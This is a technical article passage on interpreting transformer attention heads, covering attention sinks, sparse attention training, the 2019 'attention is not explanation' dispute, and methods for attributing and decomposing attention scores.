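When the model reads the prompt with full attention, heads can average over hundreds of tokens and store the result in the residual stream at a later token. For example, Shan and colleagues found rough running counts stored at each record in a text. While generating the answer, another head needs to read only that later token to retrieve the statistic. Answers can therefore stay robust when small weights are dropped during generation, even if the model relied on dense averaging while reading the prompt.

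Another difficulty is that Qwen3.5-27B is a hybrid. Many of its layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the whole text that truncation doesn't affect. Joshi and colleagues found that hybrids tolerate truncation better than standard transformers, especially at small sizes. Perhaps the linear layers do the averaging and the softmax heads mainly do lookups, though nobody has shown this. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 is about as robust, and most of its layers use a sliding window instead of linear attention.

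Some benchmarks are too insensitive to reveal a loss. On LongBench-v2, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about long documents, Llama-3.1-8B got 26.6% right with all tokens in memory and 26.0% with a tenth of the memory, filled only with the first and most recent tokens. Guessing would give 25%. On RULER, keeping only the first and most recent tokens cut the model's average score from 81.6 to 46.4, even with half of the memory.

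Mathematics is a stricter test because the prompts are short and the models write about 25,000 tokens on average, so nearly every key and value vector comes from a token generated under truncation. Qwen3.5-27B passes this test at 50-fold sparsity, which is good evidence that its softmax heads don't need the whole context for such problems. But 2% of 25,000 tokens is still 500 per query, so a head can still average over many tokens. A limit set as a percentage also grows with the text, so it never forces a head to have a sparse pattern. The test with a few dozen retrieved tokens does force this, and Qwen3.5-27B passed it too, but only after processing the prompt with full attention.

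## Whether a pattern shows what a head computes

Truncation tests show which attention weights a model can do without on a given task, but not what a head does with the remaining weights. Researchers often infer this from the attention pattern, assuming that a word matters if a head attends to it. In 2019, two papers disputed this assumption, using networks simpler than transformers.

### The 2019 dispute

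Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied networks in which a recurrent layer reads the text in both directions and an attention layer then takes a weighted average of the resulting vectors. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

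Neither held reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the weights highlighted "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006.

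The recurrent layer is probably part of the reason. It mixes information across words before the attention layer, so the vector at "was" can also record that the review is negative. When Jain and Wallace used a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers mix information across tokens too, so the same problem arises in every layer after the first.

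Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights didn't come from any trained model, because Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. They first tested whether the tasks need attention at all by retraining the networks with all weights fixed at 1/*n*. If equal weights do just as well, the learned pattern can't explain much. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that goes up to 1, hardly changed on news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960, but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of possible diabetes patients.

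They then transferred the learned attention weights to a simpler network that reads each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the transferred ones. The transferred weights therefore contained information about which words matter. Weights from a model trained to imitate the original's predictions with a different attention pattern scored only 0.503. But on a similar task about anaemia, the imitating model's weights did as well as the original ones.

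So a pattern can be informative about the input even when other patterns would give the same prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how researchers responded by switching heads off instead of only looking at them. But if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect. Kamath and colleagues had this problem with the "Aunt Sally" text. To stop the model from completing the name, they had to change what 3% to 10% of its heads read. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

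### A sparse pattern that retrieves nothing

An attention sink is the clearest example of a misleading sparse pattern. A softmax head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. It can still output almost nothing by attending to a token with a very small value vector.

Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.02, and 5% on tokens whose value vectors average to a vector of length 1. The output then has length at most 0.07. The effective number of tokens is about 1.1, as it would be for a successful lookup, but the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

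This would also explain why deleting the sink is so damaging. If the first token is removed and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the other tokens' contribution grows twentyfold, and the idle head writes a full-sized vector. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount that Xiao and colleagues, who named the attention sink, saw perplexity rise by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens dropped out of a model's memory. Keeping four of those tokens brought perplexity back to its earlier level. In a model with 15 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention weight, and 83% in one layer.

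Not everyone agrees that a head is idle when it attends to a sink. Rizwan and colleagues mention another account, in which the model stores information at the first token and collects it later. Both accounts predict the same attention pattern, so distinguishing them requires looking at the first token's value vector, which should be close to zero if the head is idle and carry useful information if it isn't. In one example from the Markov chain models, the start token received 43% of the attention weight and changed the prediction substantially.

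In an experiment from September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues changed only the training objective. Their network had eight softmax layers and about a million parameters. Its task was to read 96 tokens, containing four key-value pairs and a lot of filler, and then return the value for one key. One version was trained only on that answer, while the other was also trained to predict the next token at every position.

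| Trained to predict | Average weight on the first token | Same, in the most affected layer | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 4.9% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| Every next token as well | 31.6% | 63.3% | 32.0% |

The first network has practically no sink. Rizwan and colleagues say an even spread of attention would give each token about 1%, but that is true only for the last token in the text. Earlier tokens have fewer tokens to attend to, so an even spread would give the first token 4.4% on average.

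They conclude that heads need a sink when they must produce an output at positions where there is nothing useful to attend to. In a single calibration run, the sink grew from 9.5% to 43.8% when they made the filler less predictable, which fits this explanation. But if only the answer counts toward the loss, training puts little pressure on the patterns at most positions, so they may just have stayed close to the uniform pattern they started with.

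The unchanged recall is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that returned any value in the text at random would get 25%, so neither version had much recall to lose. The three runs with the fuller objective also varied widely, with 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the weight on the first token. Even so, the experiment shows that much of a network's measured sparsity can depend on its training objective and little on how well it retrieves.

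### Letting a head do nothing

If sinks exist because the weights must sum to 1, they should disappear when that rule does. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, tested this with a rectified softmax:

$$a_j = \frac{\max(e^{s_j} - 1,\ 0)}{\sum_m \left|e^{s_m} - 1\right|}$$

A token with a negative score gets a weight of exactly zero but still counts in the denominator. For scores of (2, −1, −1, −1), the first token gets 77% and the others get 0%. If all the scores are negative, every weight is zero and so is the output. The sign of a score, which has no meaning under softmax, now determines whether the token gets any weight.

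The attention sinks disappeared with softpick. In a softmax model with 340 million parameters, 63% of heads gave the first token more than 30% of their weight on average. In the softpick model, no head did, and 99.3% of all attention weights were exactly zero. One softmax head attended almost entirely to the first token in every example text. The corresponding softpick head switched off completely on one text and attended to a few particular tokens on the others.

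Exact zeros alone aren't enough to eliminate attention sinks. In shorter training runs, Zuhri and colleagues also tried a version that sets negative scores to zero but makes the remaining weights sum to 1. By the same criterion, 25.6% of its heads still had sinks, compared with 34.9% for softmax and none for softpick.

The smaller softpick model did about as well as its softmax counterpart, but at 1.8 billion parameters softpick was clearly worse. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax. One possible reason is that 20.9% of its heads produced no output on at least 95% of tokens. However, heads that are idle on almost all tokens can still matter on the few where they are active. Switching such heads off permanently made little difference to the larger model, but it cut the smaller model's accuracy on the same test from 37% to 19%.

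### Training a model to use fewer connections

Sinks are one reason to want attention patterns that are easier to read. Another is that even a simple behaviour usually involves many heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, further train an existing model to do nearly the same job with far fewer connections between tokens.

They give every pair of tokens a gate, $g_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1:

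$$o_i = W_O \sum_j g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's next-token loss at a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases when it is above. The formula uses the model's existing queries and keys, so training can start from the original parameters.

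| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Gates left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so the loss rose slightly. The sparse OLMo scored close to the original on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a sparse one-billion-parameter Llama model found planted items as often as a dense one. The sparse model kept about 0.4% of its connections, which at 8,192 tokens still leaves an average of at least 16 tokens per query.

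To measure how much simpler the models had become, Draye and colleagues paired each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. They replaced each component's output, one at a time, with its output on the altered prompt, and ranked the components by how much this shifted the model's preference for the right answer. They then looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of that preference. For copying a letter from a repeated string, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed nine, most of them with clean induction patterns. On other tasks, such as identifying who received a gift, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer individual connections.

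The drop in connections is partly by design, because nearly all the gates are closed. The drop in heads is more informative. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from the concept "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. The drop in heads also cut the time to trace a prompt in this way from hours to minutes.

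Sinks mostly vanished as well. In the original GPT-2, attention to the start token increases after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, it is concentrated in the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on. The formula suggests that this is because a head can switch off by closing its gates instead of attending to the start token, since the gates act after the softmax and nothing rescales the weights afterward. But the softmax denominator includes every token, so a token whose gate is closed can still lower the weights of the others.

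### Is it still the same circuit?

An objection to this procedure is that it changes the model it is supposed to explain. Both models trained for hundreds of thousands of further steps, which is long enough to learn new ways of doing the same tasks.

Draye and colleagues measured this on GPT-2. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse model overlapped with those in the original by about 40% to 50%. Whether that is more than chance depends on how many heads they compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of ten would overlap by 7% on average, and two random sets of 60 by 42%. For individual connections, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

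They accept that the sparse model is not just a pruned copy. They say they aren't trying to preserve the original circuit, which they consider needlessly spread out, and they expect the circuit to be reorganised. That is a fair answer if the sparse model is meant to replace the original, but if the goal is to find out how the original GPT-2 works, the small circuit is only a hypothesis to test on the original.

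The sparse GPT-2 can't have kept all of the original model's computation. Its 144 heads together have about a third as many open connections as one head with every gate open. The first-layer heads that average over the last 50 or so tokens can't keep doing so with so few connections, so the sparse model must collect the same information another way or work without it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Draye co-wrote, cites the sparse models' success as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. But as with models trained with exact zeros, that success doesn't show what the original weights did.

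The survey also describes an earlier attempt to make networks readable, which used an activation function designed to make each neuron respond to a single concept. Many neurons did, but the remaining information moved into weak activations, which a later normalisation step amplified again. Sparse attention could similarly shift computation into the feed-forward layers, and counting heads and connections wouldn't reveal the shift.

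### What produces the scores

A pattern shows where a head attends but not why. To find out why, Kamath and colleagues break each attention score into parts. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few interpretable directions called features. If the vector at token *i* is a sum of features $f_m$ with strengths $\alpha_m$, and the vector at token *j* is a sum of features $h_r$ with strengths $\beta_r$, the score is

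$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_m \sum_r \alpha_m\, \beta_r\ (W_Q f_m)\cdot(W_K h_r)$$

apart from bias terms and whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so sorting the terms by size shows which pairs account for the score. Kamath and colleagues call these query-key attributions.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The pattern shows some heads attending to the tokens of option B (1945), the correct answer, but it would look much the same if the model always chose the middle option. The attributions show that these heads respond to a "correct answer" feature at 1945. The model's answer changed when Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature on option B and added it to another option.

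Two heads can attend to the same token for opposite reasons. When a model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another group does so if they don't, as when the colour in the question is red. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads made the first group stop attending to "banana" and the second group start, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

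This method works best on sparse patterns because it explains one score at a time. Some tokens matter because a head avoids them, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find these tokens. For the bright-spot row, explaining the four high scores would leave 77% of the attention weight unexplained.

### Several behaviours in one head

Even a correct explanation of a head on one text may not hold on others. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool for examining a head over a broad sample of text and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One head was already known for helping to measure the width of a line, which it does by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It turned out to do two other things:

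- The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
- It also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours form separate clusters, so the behaviours are probably distinct. All three patterns are sparse, and their shape doesn't show that the head has three functions. Even the simple rule about years was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried every year from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cutoff that neither the patterns nor the attributions had suggested.

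A head may use information that an earlier head copied to a position, rather than the token at that position. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The word itself is irrelevant, but an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to its position from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head seems to respond to a country that doesn't fit the context. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

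Luger and colleagues tested a related behaviour of this head with 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. Taking a high weight to mean "these belong together" would have been wrong almost every time. The head's behaviour was much less regular in ordinary text, so they think they have found only part of what it does.

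### One behaviour spread over several heads

Sometimes a single head may be too small a unit to explain. If a computation is spread across several heads, and each head also takes part in other computations, no single head's pattern will show that computation. Researchers call this arrangement attention superposition.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention superposition by training a replacement for one layer of an 18-layer model. The replacement had 100,000 features, and each could move information with its own combination of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They describe the work as preliminary and this result as moderate support for attention superposition.

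He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 small units, of which only 128 are active at any token. They did the same on a smaller scale for Pythia-160M. Each unit writes in one direction, so its output is a single number. About a quarter of the learned units were spread over several of the original heads.

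In their arithmetic example, three units together carry the first number in the prompt "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. The attention weight on "36" would look like one retrieval, although no single unit identifies the number.

Luger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Progress on Attention*, nevertheless say they know of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. A replacement that works better with distributed units shows that those units describe a layer efficiently, but the original model may not be organised that way. The method also causes some of the splitting, because an induction head that can copy any token writes in many directions and so has to be split among units that each write in only one.

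The clearest small example is the pair of opposing heads that solves linear regression, because neither head computes the gradient step alone. Some features in the replacement layer that Jermyn and colleagues trained had a similar form, attending positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, but their function is unclear.

### Finding the statistic in a dense head

A sparse pattern suggests which tokens to examine. A dense pattern is much less informative, because a head that computes a word frequency and a head that computes a covariance can have almost identical patterns. The expansion of softmax attention into a mean plus a covariance suggests that a better test is to multiply all of a head's scores by the same number and see how its output changes.

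| Scores multiplied by | Head that averages evenly | Head that adds a covariance | Head that looks up one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Only the mean is left | The token is lost in the average |
| ½ | No change | The difference from the mean is halved | Little change if the score gap is wide |
| −1 | No change | The difference from the mean is reversed | The head reads the lowest-scoring tokens |

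The first row applies Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test to a single head. They retrained the whole network with equal weights, which shows whether a task needs a pattern at all. Without retraining, the test shows whether this particular model relies on the pattern. Subtracting the output at −1 from the output at 1 and halving the result removes the mean and all other even terms, as the paired regression heads do, and leaves mainly the covariance.

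The next measurement is how much each token contributes to the output. For a direction *u* that a later layer reads, token *j* contributes

$$a_{ij}\ u\cdot(W_O v_j)$$

For units with a single output direction, He, Wang and colleagues call the list of these contributions the *z* pattern. It can differ sharply from the attention pattern because contributions can be negative. Suppose that, in the bright-spot row, $u\cdot(W_O v_j)$ is 1 for the four bright tokens and −1 for the other 1,996. The bright tokens then contribute 0.23 and the others −0.77, for a total of −0.54, so the tokens that look like background determine the sign. Choosing *u* is difficult because it requires knowing what later layers do with the output.

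Once the contributions suggest a candidate, such as the share of words in French, it should predict the head's output on new texts, including longer ones. Longer texts help distinguish a frequency from a count, because repeating a text doubles the count but leaves the frequency unchanged. Changing the order of the tokens is another useful check, at least in the first layer, where earlier heads haven't yet mixed them. Reordering wouldn't change the output of a pure frequency head, but it would somewhat change the output of the GPT-2 heads that favour recent tokens.

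A good prediction still doesn't show that the model uses the statistic, because many properties of a text vary together. French texts, for example, also contain more accents. A stronger test is to move the statistic from one text to another and see whether the prediction changes with it, as Gibson and colleagues did with Markov chains. A similar test in a language model may have to replace the outputs of several heads at once. In the regression models, replacing the output of only one head in a pair would disrupt the cancellation between them and produce a large error.
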